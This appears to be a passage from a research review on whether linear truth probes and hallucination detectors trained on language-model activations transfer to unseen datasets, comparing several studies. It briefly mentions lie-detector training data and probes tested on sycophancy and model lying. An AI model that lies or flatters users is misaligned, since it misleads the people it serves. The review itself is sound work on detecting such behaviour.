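Two studies of question answering have more encouraging results for pooling, though on an easier test. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on four datasets together and found strong, stable performance on all four with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. *HaluNet* (2025) found that training on all its sources was usually the most stable choice. Pooled training also beat training on the target dataset alone on Llama3-8B and on two of three targets for Qwen3-14B. Pooling therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on the datasets in the pool. But *DRIFT*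 tested its pooled detector on the same four datasets it was trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on a fifth.

A few well-chosen examples may help a probe more than many extra datasets. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight probes that differed mainly in their training data. Besides the persona test, they used three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it.

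| Usual companion of truth | How the test reverses the link |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely |
| The speaker's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes something false |
| Following instructions | The false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it |

All eight probes failed at least one test. The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, plus examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and had the best overall performance. These results don't establish a minimum number of datasets, but they fit the earlier argument that a dataset is useful for the correlations it breaks. Forty datasets could still lack any example in which the true answer conflicts with the user's instruction.

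### Why fine-tuning gains more from variety

Training on more varied data helped the fine-tuned model more than it helped the probes. In the experiment on the number of tasks, fine-tuning did worse than probing with one training task but much better with many. With all 14 tasks, it scored about 7 points higher than the mass-mean probe and about 8 points higher than logistic regression.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning can change how the model computes its internal numbers, whereas a linear probe can only reweight the numbers a frozen model already computes. When the training data covers one narrow task, this extra freedom gives the model more ways to learn that task's quirks. Such quirks are less useful across many tasks, and the model can get better at comparing an answer with a question or a summary with an article. The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of being prompted to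 judge whether the answer was correct, while most items given to the probes had no such prompt.

To test what fine-tuning had changed, Liu and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on the original LLaMA2-7b-chat to the fine-tuned model's activations, without retraining the probes.

| Probe | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.24% | 75.16% |
| Mass-mean | 70.47% | 74.46% |

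The fine-tuned model's own judgments were 77.67% accurate, so the old probes closed more than half of the gap. Fine-tuning seems to have separated true and false answers more clearly along a direction that already existed. This is some of the better evidence in the paper that the probes found something meaningful, because a direction made up of accidental features would have no obvious reason to become more accurate. It isn't conclusive, because the probes and the fine-tuned model learned from the same datasets and could have picked up the same cues.

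The result also suggests a limit to how much adding datasets can improve a probe. If the frozen model separates true from false answers only weakly, a better estimate of the truth direction won't widen that separation.

### How new were the new tasks?

The three test tasks closely resemble tasks in the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this indirectly through their choice of worked examples for the baselines. For short-answer question answering, they took examples from HotpotQA, a training dataset, because its format was close to the test task's. HotpotQA also uses the same template, a question followed by an answer, and GPT-4 wrote its false answers under similar instructions. For sentence completion, they took examples from ARC because both are multiple-choice tasks.

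The long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA in the training data are even closer to the test data, but this overlap doesn't seem to have helped the mass-mean probe much. It did worst on Natural Questions, at 58.52%, and best on SciQ, which has no long-answer version in the training data. Logistic regression may have benefited more, since it beat asking the model by 7 points on Natural Questions.

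False answers written by GPT models are another possible link between the training and test data. A probe could learn patterns in the mistakes GPT-4 invents, or in how it phrases them, and then use those patterns on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the two summarization datasets. If this were the main reason the probes succeed, they should beat asking the model by a much larger margin on those four datasets than on the four whose wrong options already existed. The average scores for each group show little sign of that.

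| Source of wrong answers | Asking the model | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (four datasets) | 64.9% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| The datasets' own wrong options (four datasets) | 64.6% | 68.5% | 71.5% |

The mass-mean probe's lead is larger on the datasets without GPT-4's answers. The groups contain different tasks, so the cue may still have helped somewhat, but it can't account for the whole result.

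Researchers could remove the cue by having each source write both true and false answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, built to study how the amount of training data affects lie detectors. In the families where a model produces its own lies, it also includes text that the model did not generate, so that a probe can't use the text's origin as a shortcut. The collection averages about 5,800 transcripts per family, compared with at most 800 training examples per dataset in the forty-dataset experiment.

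### Does the result justify the word "universal"?

A single boundary in the combined vector of attention heads can combine several task-specific features instead of representing one truth feature. Suppose head A outputs +1 for right answers to questions, −1 for wrong ones, and 0 for summaries, while head B does the same for summaries and outputs 0 for questions. A probe that adds the two outputs classifies both tasks perfectly, even though no head separates right from wrong on both. The probe fails on a third task if only head C separates right from wrong there.

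The procedure makes such a patchwork possible because it picks heads for their accuracy on particular datasets. The transfer to unseen tasks is some evidence against a pure patchwork, but weaker evidence where a test task is closely related to one in the training data. It would help to know how accurate the probe remains when it uses only heads that work on many tasks.

It is also unclear whether the shared signal is truth. The task in HellaSwag is to choose a suitable ending to a description, and in Story Cloze, to a four-sentence story. The wrong endings are poor continuations, not false claims about the world. A probe that detects whether an answer fits its context could do well on these tasks, on film reviews, and on many factual questions. The probes beat answer probability by 8 to 10 points on average, so they measure more than how likely the text is, but they might still measure some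 broader kind of fit.

All the experiments used small models from 2023. Liu and colleagues repeated the cross-task test on two more of them.

| Model | Asking the model | Answer probability | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 64.76% | 60.92% | 69.24% | 70.47% |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 72.65% | 66.11% | 72.57% | 73.88% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.10% | 64.30% | 72.15% | 77.11% |

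They conclude that the truthfulness hyperplane tends to become more pronounced in more advanced models. But they tested only three models, and the smaller Mistral model beat the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* supports a similar trend for negation.

The practical benefit of the probe may shrink as models improve. From the weaker LLaMA2 model to the stronger one, the mass-mean probe's accuracy rose by about 3 points, while the accuracy of asking the model rose by about 8. The probe's lead over asking the model fell from 5.7 to 1.2 points, and logistic regression lost its lead altogether. The large lead on Mistral-7b is partly due to a weak baseline, because that version of Mistral was not trained to follow instructions and its answers were close to guessing on four of the eight datasets.

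Liu and colleagues left 70-billion-parameter models to future work. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* has since trained a joint probe on Llama-3.3-70B, but the probe's training data included every test domain. Evidence on other detectors is less favorable. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), no method did better than random on new data, and Azizian and colleagues concluded from widespread transfer failures that there is no single universal truth signal.

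Liu and colleagues write only that a universal hyperplane "may indeed exist". They concede that their datasets differ from real-world text and that they tried only two kinds of probe. They also note that some labels may not match what the model has learned, which could partly explain the low scores on Natural Questions, where even in-domain logistic regression reached only 67.34%.

They also did not test whether the model uses the direction they found. An intervention like Marks and Tegmark's, repeated on several unseen tasks, would be a much stronger test of a universal truth direction than classification accuracy. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) also raises this gap, and objects that collecting dozens of datasets is expensive even if each contributes only a few examples. It proposes supplementing the probe's activation inputs with measures that don't depend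 on the task, such as statistics of the token probabilities. That could reduce the number of datasets needed, but token probabilities are a nuisance feature when a false answer is more likely than a true one.

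## Which single training set transfers best?

Studies that compare training sets differ on which one transfers best, and the ranking seems to depend heavily on the test datasets. Their results are more consistent on which training sets to avoid.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, which mishajw posted on LessWrong in February 2024, is probably the largest public comparison. Using Llama-2-13b-chat, mishajw trained 1,440 probes, one for each combination of 18 datasets, eight methods and ten layers, and tested every probe on every dataset. Training used 400 questions per probe, and each test used up to 2,000 others.

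Eight of the datasets came from Burns and colleagues, five from Marks and Tegmark, and five from *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. Each group of datasets has its own format.

| Source | Content | How the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Sentiment of reviews, topics of texts, inference, cause and effect, everyday physics, yes/no questions | With one of two possible answers |
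| Zou and colleagues | Exam and common-sense questions with two to five options | With an answer, then "The probability of the answer being plausible is" |
| Marks and Tegmark | Simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers | With the statement itself |

In the last group, mishajw merged the city, Spanish and number sets with their opposites, so the city set includes negated statements. The other two sets join pairs of city statements, one with "and" and the other with "or", and have no negated versions.

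The eight methods all produce a linear probe from the last token's activation.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Uses truth labels | Compares answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Average of true items minus average of false ones | Yes | No |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Mass-mean direction corrected by the inverse covariance | Yes | No |
| Logistic regression | Minimizes classification error | Yes | No |
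| Grouped logistic regression | The same, after subtracting each question's average activation | Yes | Yes |
| CCS | Looks for consistent probabilities across opposite answers | No | Yes |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Direction along which activations vary most | No | No |
| Grouped PCA | The same, after subtracting each question's average activation | No | Yes |
| Linear artificial tomography | Direction along which differences between random pairs vary most | No | No |

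The four methods without labels still need some to decide which end of the direction means "true".

### Recovered accuracy

Some of the 18 datasets are much harder than others, so mishajw measured how much of the achievable accuracy a probe keeps on a new dataset. To set a benchmark for each test dataset, mishajw trained probes on that dataset with every method and layer, picked the best one on validation questions, and recorded its accuracy on test questions. A transferred probe's recovered accuracy is

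$$\min\left(100\%,\ \frac{\text{accuracy of the transferred probe}}{\text{benchmark accuracy}}\right)$$

If the benchmark is 90% and the transferred probe scores 72%, it recovers 80%.

A simple average of this measure would favor probes trained on datasets that are hard to transfer to, because those probes score well on their own training data without having to transfer. mishajw therefore compared each pair of probes only on the datasets that neither had trained on, and chose the probe with the most wins. The comparisons used validation questions and the reported scores used test questions, so luck on particular questions shouldn't inflate the winner's score much. But both used the same 18 datasets, so the winner might do worse on a new dataset.

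One commenter objected that a random probe would recover 100% of its accuracy, presumably because it does equally badly everywhere. mishajw replied that every probe is compared with the best probe on each dataset, so a random probe would probably do poorly. This answers the objection as stated, but guessing still scores well on hard datasets. With two possible answers, guessing is right about 50% of the time, which counts as 80% recovered accuracy if the best probe reaches only 62.5%. If the best probe reaches 100%, a probe needs 80% accuracy to get the same score.

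| Benchmark | Recovered by guessing | Accuracy needed to recover 80% | Share of the benchmark's lead over guessing that this keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 56% | 72% | 55% |
| 70% | 71% | 56% | 30% |

Another commenter asked about the probes' actual accuracy. mishajw replied that the benchmarks had looked sensible but were missing from the post, apart from the 99.3% for the "and" statements. Without the other benchmarks, readers can't convert recovered accuracy into ordinary accuracy.

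Random probes can also beat guessing. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that random linear probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets from Burns and colleagues. Against a benchmark of 95%, that would count as 79% recovered. This figure is inflated because the test labels were used to decide which end of each random direction meant "true". It also comes from different models than the ones in mishajw's experiment. Most trained probes in that experiment recovered no more than 80%, so a random probe would be unlikely to exceed that across all 18 datasets. Random probes would still be a better baseline than guessing.

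### Two different winners

The probe that transferred best was a mass-mean probe trained on DBpedia-14, a topic-classification dataset, at layer 21 of 40. It recovered 92.8% on average. Of the probes from layer 13 onward, 36% recovered more than 80%, while probes from layer 9 or earlier did poorly. mishajw took these results as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model, but noted that the imperfect recovery could also mean the model represents truth in several highly correlated ways.

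Changing the best probe's method, training set or layer one at a time made little difference. DBpedia-14 was therefore only slightly better than other training sets used with the same method and layer.

Probes trained on the "and" statements about cities did best on average. This is compatible with the contest result, because a dataset can win the contest with a single combination of method and layer, but it needs to work well with many of them to have a high average. For example, if one training set recovers 93%, 80% and 70% with three methods and another recovers 90%, 89% and 88%, the first produces the best probe but the second has the better average. The average matters more to a researcher who can't test many combinations.

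The choice of method mattered less than the choice of dataset, except that linear discriminant analysis did better than the mass-mean probe on its training dataset but worse on new ones. Marks reported the same finding in the comments, and it fits Marks and Tegmark's decision to drop the covariance correction when applying a probe to a new dataset.

The training sets fell into three clusters that matched the papers they came from.

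| Source of the datasets | As training sets | As test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Best | Easiest |
| Zou and colleagues | Second | Hardest |
| Marks and Tegmark, except the "and" statements | Worst | Second |

Part of this ranking could come from how success is measured. If a probe has to score the right answer above as many as four wrong ones, random guessing succeeds as little as 20% of the time, which would make the datasets of Zou and colleagues look harder to transfer to.

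The number of datasets in each group also affects a probe's average. A probe trained on one of Burns and colleagues' datasets is tested on 17 others, seven of them from its own group, while a probe from either of the other groups has only four from its own. If every probe recovered 95% on datasets from its own group and 85% on the rest, the average would be 89.1% for the first probe and 87.4% for the others, even though all of them transfer equally well. Giving each group equal weight would remove this advantage, and mishajw's public code should make that recalculation fairly easy. This effect can't explain the lead of the "and" statements, which belong to one of the smaller groups.

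### Why might topic classification work so well?

DBpedia-14 contains short encyclopedic texts in 14 categories. Burns and colleagues turned each text into a question with two options, the right category and a random wrong one, in random order. The prompt ends with either "choice 1" or "choice 2", and the label records whether that choice is right. The task doesn't require the model to judge a factual claim about the world.

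This construction removes several nuisance features. Each text appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, so everything before the answer cancels when a mass-mean probe subtracts the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The random order makes "choice 1" and "choice 2" right about equally often, so the final words alone don't predict the label. In Burns and colleagues' version of PIQA, a dataset about everyday physics, the answers are whole sentences, so right and wrong answers could still differ in style or plausibility.

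Variety of content is a less convincing explanation. DBpedia-14's fourteen categories allow 182 pairs of a right and a wrong category, while AG News, a news dataset with the same prompts, has four categories, which allow only 12. If variety mattered much, training on DBpedia-14 should clearly beat training on AG News and other narrow sets, but the winning probe did nearly as well with other training data. Burns and colleagues also found that CCS probes trained on IMDB, which contains only film reviews, transferred about as well as those trained on DBpedia-14.

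The position of the answer may matter more. mishajw suggested that probes from two of the groups had specialized in the token that reveals whether the text is true. In Zou and colleagues' datasets, the extra phrase comes after that token, so it is no longer the last one. This could explain why these probes transfer less well to those datasets.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives this idea some support. In the model GPT-J, adding "That's right!" or a request for a judgment after the answer made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. CCS lost less accuracy eight layers earlier, and logistic regression was hardly affected. A probe from a middle layer, like mishajw's winner, may therefore depend less on where the answer appears.

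A shared format does not guarantee transfer, however. Marks and Tegmark's "larger" and "smaller" statements differ by only one word, but their 13B mass-mean probe trained on "larger" statements was only 7% accurate on "smaller" ones. The 70B probe reached 55%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone, and it scored 0% on the same test because the number words that go with "true" in "larger" statements go with "false" in "smaller" ones. The 13B probe thus did little better than a classifier with no access to activations.

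### Why "and" but not "or"?

The success of the "and" statements surprised mishajw and Marks. Marks guessed that these statements help a probe find truth in a broader sense than correct recall of a fact, but had no firm explanation. Marks said that the "or" statements had never transferred well to or from other datasets.

The difference can't come from how many of a statement's halves are true. In the original data, true "and" statements have two true halves and false ones have 0.83 on average. True "or" statements average 1.17 and false ones have none, so the gap between true and false statements is 1.17 in both sets.

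A more promising explanation is that probes learn to detect whether a statement contains a falsehood. Every false "and" statement contains a false half and no true one does, so a probe trained on them can learn to detect falsehoods, which also works for simple statements. All false "or" statements contain a false half too, but so do 83% of the true ones, so detecting falsehoods would hardly separate them. Smaller models can also struggle to evaluate "or", as Long and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which case the training labels would match the model's representation poorly.

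Marks also suggested that negations made the merged datasets transfer worse, which would give the "and" set an advantage. But this can't explain the difference between the "and" and "or" sets, because neither had negations.

### Do these probes detect more than likely text?

A probe could transfer well by detecting text that is likely under the model. To check, mishajw tested all the probes on TruthfulQA, where many false answers sound plausible. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% measured something beyond likelihood. Many of them still did worse than prompting the model to judge the answers.

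A commenter objected that TruthfulQA's answer key is unreliable. Some answers may be out of date, such as which countries have longer working hours than Mexico, and others are contested, such as the answer to "Are you conscious?" Bad labels would lower even a perfect truth probe's score, so they make the check noisier without clearly favoring the probes.

Marks recommended negated statements instead, because the more likely sentence is often the false one. mishajw replied that negated statements could separate truth from likelihood but not from what people believe, and doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from people's beliefs either. Marks agreed on both points. Two of the merged datasets include negated statements, so they already provide some of this evidence.

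Surface wording does not explain all the transfer either. The wording-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* scored 50% on negated Spanish statements after training on affirmative and negated city statements. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes scored 96% in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model.

### Winners and losers in other studies

Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews transferred best, with an average accuracy of 71.8%. This was 0.6 points higher than the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, a difference smaller than the paper's upper bound of 0.8 points on the standard error. They speculated that easy tasks make the difference between right and wrong answers especially pronounced. Like Orgad and colleagues, they give full credit to a probe that reverses its answers on a new dataset.

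TruthfulQA was a poor training set in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found the same in eight models. There, probes trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on science questions, common-sense questions and fact-checking claims. On HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and correct answers, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the signal was present, but the direction learned from TruthfulQA was almost perpendicular to the one learned from HaluEval.

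| Study | Transferred well | Transferred badly |
|---|---|---|
| mishajw | DBpedia-14, "and" statements | "Or" statements |
| Burns and colleagues | Amazon reviews | No clear loser |
| Marks and Tegmark | Statements paired with their opposites | Likely and unlikely nonfactual text |
| Azizian and colleagues | Factual-recall sets, to one another | Biology and mathematics |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Each of five kinds of truth, to the others | Sycophancy and one kind of lying |
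| *The Confidence Manifold* | Not compared | TruthfulQA |

These studies use different models, and the ranking may not carry over between models. mishajw got very different results in some early experiments with the 7B version of Llama 2. In the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe did poorly when trained on city statements and their negations but well when trained on number comparisons, and they couldn't explain why.

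### Does any property predict transfer?

Simpler training sets do not consistently transfer better. Burns and colleagues' best training set was an easy task, but in mishajw's comparison the simplest statements were generally the worst to train on. The two results may involve different kinds of simplicity, because short statements are not necessarily strongly separated into true and false in the model's activations. Measuring that separation directly for each training set would be a better test.

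A training set doesn't seem to need a broad range of topics to transfer well, since film reviews matched DBpedia-14 in one study and statements about cities had the best average in another. Logical form mattered a great deal in mishajw's comparison, but that evidence comes from one "and" set and one "or" set on the same topic. Repeating the comparison on other topics would show whether "and" statements are useful in general.

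Similarity between the training and test data predicts transfer most consistently, as the clusters by source paper suggest. The "best" training set therefore depends partly on which datasets a researcher chose for testing. For example, adding ten more simple-statement datasets to mishajw's collection could change which training set ranks first, even if the probes stayed the same.

The sets that will transfer poorly are easier to predict. In TruthfulQA and likely text, the label is linked to something such as popular belief or text probability, and that link can be absent or reversed in other datasets. Someone who needs a single training set could exclude sets with such links, then compare the rest on several formats close to the intended use, including at least one where the likelier answer is false.

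## Why did other studies find that mixing tasks does not help?

In the main negative result, Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six datasets did much worse on a seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Liu and colleagues used an easier standard, comparing their cross-task probes with the model's own judgments, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They still conflict somewhat, most likely because Azizian and colleagues probed answers the models had written, whereas Liu and colleagues supplied the answers. Neither study tested this explanation.

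### Seven datasets of the models' own answers

Azizian and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each model answered general knowledge questions from Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD (the last two with a supporting text), biology questions from BioASQ, simple arithmetic problems from SVAMP and harder word problems from GSM8K. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from the last layer or from three quarters of the way through the model, at the token that ends the answer or the one before it. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen, and the other combinations gave similar ones.

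Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but less well between these datasets and the biology and mathematics sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

The researchers conclude that the different directions cause the poor transfer. But a correlation of 0.59 means that cosine similarity accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.000038 implies. That value is consistent with treating all 42 combinations of a training set and a different test set as independent. Cosine similarity is the same whichever dataset in a pair is used for training, so there are only 21 different values, all from seven probes.

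They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes worked about as well as the originals, but for most pairs of datasets, the two probes had less than 15% overlap in which of the activation's 3,584 numbers they used. The low overlap is weaker evidence of separate truth signals than it looks, because when several numbers carry nearly the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can affect which one it keeps. Training two sparse probes on different halves of the same dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal is the same.

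### What happened when they mixed the tasks

The table lists the mixture tests on Qwen, with the target dataset being the one used for testing.

| Probe | What it learned from the target dataset | Result on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target alone | Everything | Best |
| Trained on all seven datasets | Everything, along with six other datasets | Slightly below the best |
| Seven separate probes added together | One of the seven probes | About the same as training on all seven |
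| Best combination of the other six directions | Six weights and a constant | Below the best |
| Trained on the other six datasets | Nothing | Far below the best |
| Mixture of 16 small neural networks, trained on the other six | Nothing | About the same as the linear probe trained on the other six |

To combine the other six directions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_6$, Azizian and colleagues formed

$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

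and chose the weights $\alpha_i$ using labelled answers from the target dataset. This is more help than a probe would get on a truly new dataset. Because the result still fell short, they concluded that the target's truth direction lies outside the space that the other six directions span.

The researchers used the mixture of neural networks to test whether linear probes were too simple. A gating layer selected which of the 16 networks handled each activation. They tuned settings such as the learning rate once on held-out data from the six training datasets and once on the target dataset. Neither version matched a linear probe trained on the target, so the linear probe's lack of flexibility does not seem to be the problem.

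A further experiment gives an idea of how much signal survived leave-one-out training. It used conformal prediction, a method that sets a probe's threshold so that it accepts at most a chosen share of wrong answers, in this case 30%. On unseen datasets, the probes with this threshold accepted 56% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones on average. If a probe only sorted answers into "accepted" and "rejected", its AUROC would be

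$$\frac{1+0.56-0.25}{2}\approx 0.65$$

and ranking the answers within each group would normally raise it. Leave-one-out training therefore seems to have done better than guessing on average, though not nearly well enough to rely on. The 30% limit also failed on some datasets: in the worst fifth of cases, the probes accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. A stricter version kept the average down to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

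### Do the mixture tests show orthogonal geometries?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that are task-dependent and irreconcilable. "Irreconcilable" seems too strong, because a single probe trained on all seven datasets performed almost as well as the task-specific probes. Training on those datasets did not produce a probe that works on unseen tasks, but the activations may still contain a hyperplane that does.

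Their argument from adding the probes together also fails. They reason that overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added, so the summed probe's good result confirms that the directions are roughly orthogonal. But adding two identical directions gives the same direction at twice the length, which doesn't change the ranking of answers. Only directions that point in opposite senses interfere destructively. For mass-mean probes on balanced datasets of equal size, adding the separate probes is exactly the same as joint training, whatever the angles between them. Logistic regression differs in detail, but the similar scores are still no evidence for orthogonality.

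Probes can fail on unseen tasks even if a shared truth direction exists, although this failure is harder to dismiss. Suppose the average difference between right and wrong answers on each task is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a task-specific part of length 2. All these parts are perpendicular, and individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For comparison, suppose nothing is shared and the task-specific part has length $\sqrt5$, so that a probe trained on the target does equally well in both cases. Mass-mean probes would have the following AUROCs.

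| Training data | Some of the signal is shared | None of it is shared |
|---|---|---|
| The target task | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One other task | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Six other tasks | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Best combination of six other directions | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| All seven tasks | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Training on six other tasks falls far short of training on the target in both columns. The best combination of the six directions also falls short in both, because it lacks the part of the target's direction that the other tasks don't share. If the tasks shared nothing, the score on unseen tasks would be close to 0.5, and the rough estimate of 0.65 from the conformal experiment is well above that. However, that estimate is an average over seven datasets, three of which resemble each other. The probes may have worked on those three and been useless on biology or mathematics.

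### Training on two tasks and testing on a third

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier negative result that is similarly ambiguous. LLaMA-2-13B wrote news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions, each based on a source in its prompt. A response counted as a hallucination if the source did not support it, even if it was true. Human annotators marked the unsupported words. The probes combined activations from every layer.

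The researchers measured F1, which combines the share of hallucinations a probe catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Random guessing can score highly when hallucinations are common, so they also reported the best F1 it could reach.

| Test task | Random guessing | Each other task alone | Both other tasks | The test task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
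| Conversation | 0.79 | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.06 and 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Every probe had the same amount of training data, so the mixtures contained half as many examples of each task. Probes trained on mixtures did no better than the better of the two single-task probes, apart from a gain of 0.01 on summaries. The worst result was a score of 0.06 on restaurants by a probe trained on summaries, and mixing raised that score only to the level of guessing.

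CH-Wang and colleagues describe these results as a lack of transfer. That description fits restaurants and, to a lesser extent, conversation. On summaries, however, training on the mixture beat guessing by almost as much as training on summaries did. F1 also depends on the probe's decision threshold. A score of 0.06 means the probe flagged very few of the restaurant hallucinations, which could happen even if it ranked the descriptions well.

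They suggested that either the probes had learned quirks of each task, in which case a mixture of more than two tasks might work, or no consistent hallucination signal exists. Azizian and colleagues present their six-dataset test as the answer to the first suggestion. It is a useful extension, but six datasets are still a small mixture, and two of them cover mathematics and three cover factual recall.

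### Orgad and colleagues did not test mixtures

Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on only one dataset, though other studies often cite their work as evidence against a universal truth direction. They tested transfer between ten datasets with four Mistral and Llama 3 models, again using the models' own answers. For each test dataset, they picked the token and layer that worked best on it, then trained probes on the other datasets at that same token and layer.

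Most probes scored above 0.5 on new datasets, but they rarely beat a simple baseline that uses only the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer when generating it. When they did beat it, the training and test datasets usually needed similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about films, which test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and a natural language inference set, which the researchers group as common-sense reasoning. Probes also transferred from TriviaQA to mathematics but less well in the other direction, and the researchers could not explain why.

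They suggest that the remaining transfer probably reflects information already available in the model's output scores. That is plausible, but two detectors with the same AUROC can make different mistakes. Combining the transferred probe with the baseline would show whether the probe adds anything. The baseline is also much harder to beat on some datasets than others. For Mistral-7b-instruct, it scored 0.75 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on Winobias, which is close to guessing.

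Orgad and colleagues themselves list training on diverse datasets as a possible way to improve generalization. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found poor transfer in both directions between SQuAD and RAGTruth, a hallucination dataset, and suggests that dataset-specific cues may be the cause. This failure between two single datasets also doesn't show what training on a mixture would do.

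### A mixture of only three datasets that did help

*The Confidence Manifold* reports much better results from a leave-one-out test. It trained probes on three datasets at a time, and the table gives their average AUROC on unseen science questions, common-sense questions and fact-checking claims.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three sizes | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
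| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The GPT-2 models gained very little. They are smaller than the others and are the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be responsible.

These gains probably overstate the benefit of variety. TruthfulQA is an unusually poor training set, and a probe trained on one well-chosen dataset might have done nearly as well as the mixture. The average also leaves out HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes had scored below chance. The paper justifies this by pointing out that HaluEval's format is very different from TruthfulQA's, but a general probe needs to handle unfamiliar formats. Even so, a score of 0.91 on unseen datasets is high and hard to reconcile with the view that a mixture helps only with the datasets it contains.

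### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

This result makes the other two easier to compare, because it shares some features with each of them.

| | Azizian and colleagues | *The Confidence Manifold* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 6 | 3 | 41 |
| Answers | The model's own | Supplied | Supplied |
| What the probe reads | One layer, at the end or at 75% depth | One layer, chosen for each model | Selected attention heads |
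| Measure | AUROC | AUROC | Accuracy |
| Main comparison | Probe trained on the target | Probe trained on TruthfulQA | Asking the model, and answer probability |

Whether a probe seems to generalize depends partly on what it is compared with. Logistic regression in the forty-dataset experiment scored almost 10 points lower on unseen tasks than when it was trained on them, so it also failed by the standard of Azizian and colleagues. Their leave-one-out probes might look better if compared with the model's judgments of its own answers.

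The number of datasets is a less convincing explanation. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but *The Confidence Manifold* got large gains from three datasets, half as many as Azizian and colleagues used. In the worked example with a shared signal, increasing the number of training tasks from 6 to 41 raises the AUROC on a new task only from 0.71 to 0.75. These studies don't show whether 41 datasets of the model's own answers would work, since the largest such mixture among them had six.

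Azizian and colleagues' use of AUROC rather than accuracy can't explain their negative result. A misplaced boundary lowers accuracy but leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC is the more lenient measure.

The studies may disagree partly because their probes read different activations. Liu and colleagues found that probes on attention heads beat probes on whole-layer activations by at least 3 points, a real but modest advantage, and *The Confidence Manifold* shows that a single layer can be enough. The depth of that layer may matter more. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer can vary greatly between layers even when scores on the training task are near perfect. Azizian and colleagues got similar results from layers 24 and 32 of Llama 3.1 8B but did not try the middle of the model, and *The Confidence Manifold* found layer 16 best for the same model on TruthfulQA. Azizian and colleagues also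 read the end of the answer, although Orgad and colleagues had found a stronger signal at the tokens containing the exact answer. Repeating the mixture tests at those positions would take fairly little compute.

The remaining possible explanation is the source of the answers. When researchers supply a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a probe cannot use the question's difficulty to tell them apart. But when the model writes only one answer per question, a probe can rely on difficulty instead of correctness. Signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name in a trivia question or a long chain of steps in a mathematics problem, probably differ between tasks.

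A model's success rate also varies between datasets, so unless the researcher balances the labels or centers each dataset, a probe trained on pooled data can score well by recognizing which dataset an example comes from. The training objective that Azizian and colleagues give does neither. Their plot of Qwen's activations shows that most tasks form distinct clusters, so this shortcut would be easy to learn. Their probes may have used it, but this is conjecture.

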